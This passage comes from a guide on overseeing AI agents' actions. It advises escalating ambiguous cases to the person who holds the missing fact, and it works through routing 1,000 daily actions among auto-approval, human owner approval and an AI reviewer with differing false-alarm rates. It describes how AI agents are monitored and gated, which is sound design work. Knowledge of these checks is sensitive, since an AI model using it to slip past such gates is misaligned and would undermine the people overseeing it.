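5. Ask whether the right answer depends on something that only a particular person knows, such as what the user meant or whether a colleague still needs a file. If it does, escalate the case to that person even if the AI reviewer has the better catch rate, and ask about the missing fact. "Did you also want to delete the branches on the shared server?" is easier to answer well than "Allow this command?"

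In the running example, suppose 800 of the day's 1,000 actions read files or edit code under version control, ten change the live database, and 190 are other commands. The 800 can go ahead, and a person reviews the finished code. The database's owner approves all ten changes, which takes about 20 minutes. An AI reviewer judges the other 190 and asks the user when the user's intention is unclear. It would wrongly block less than one command a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but about 70 at a rate of 39%, in which case the organisation would need a better reviewer before using this arrangement.
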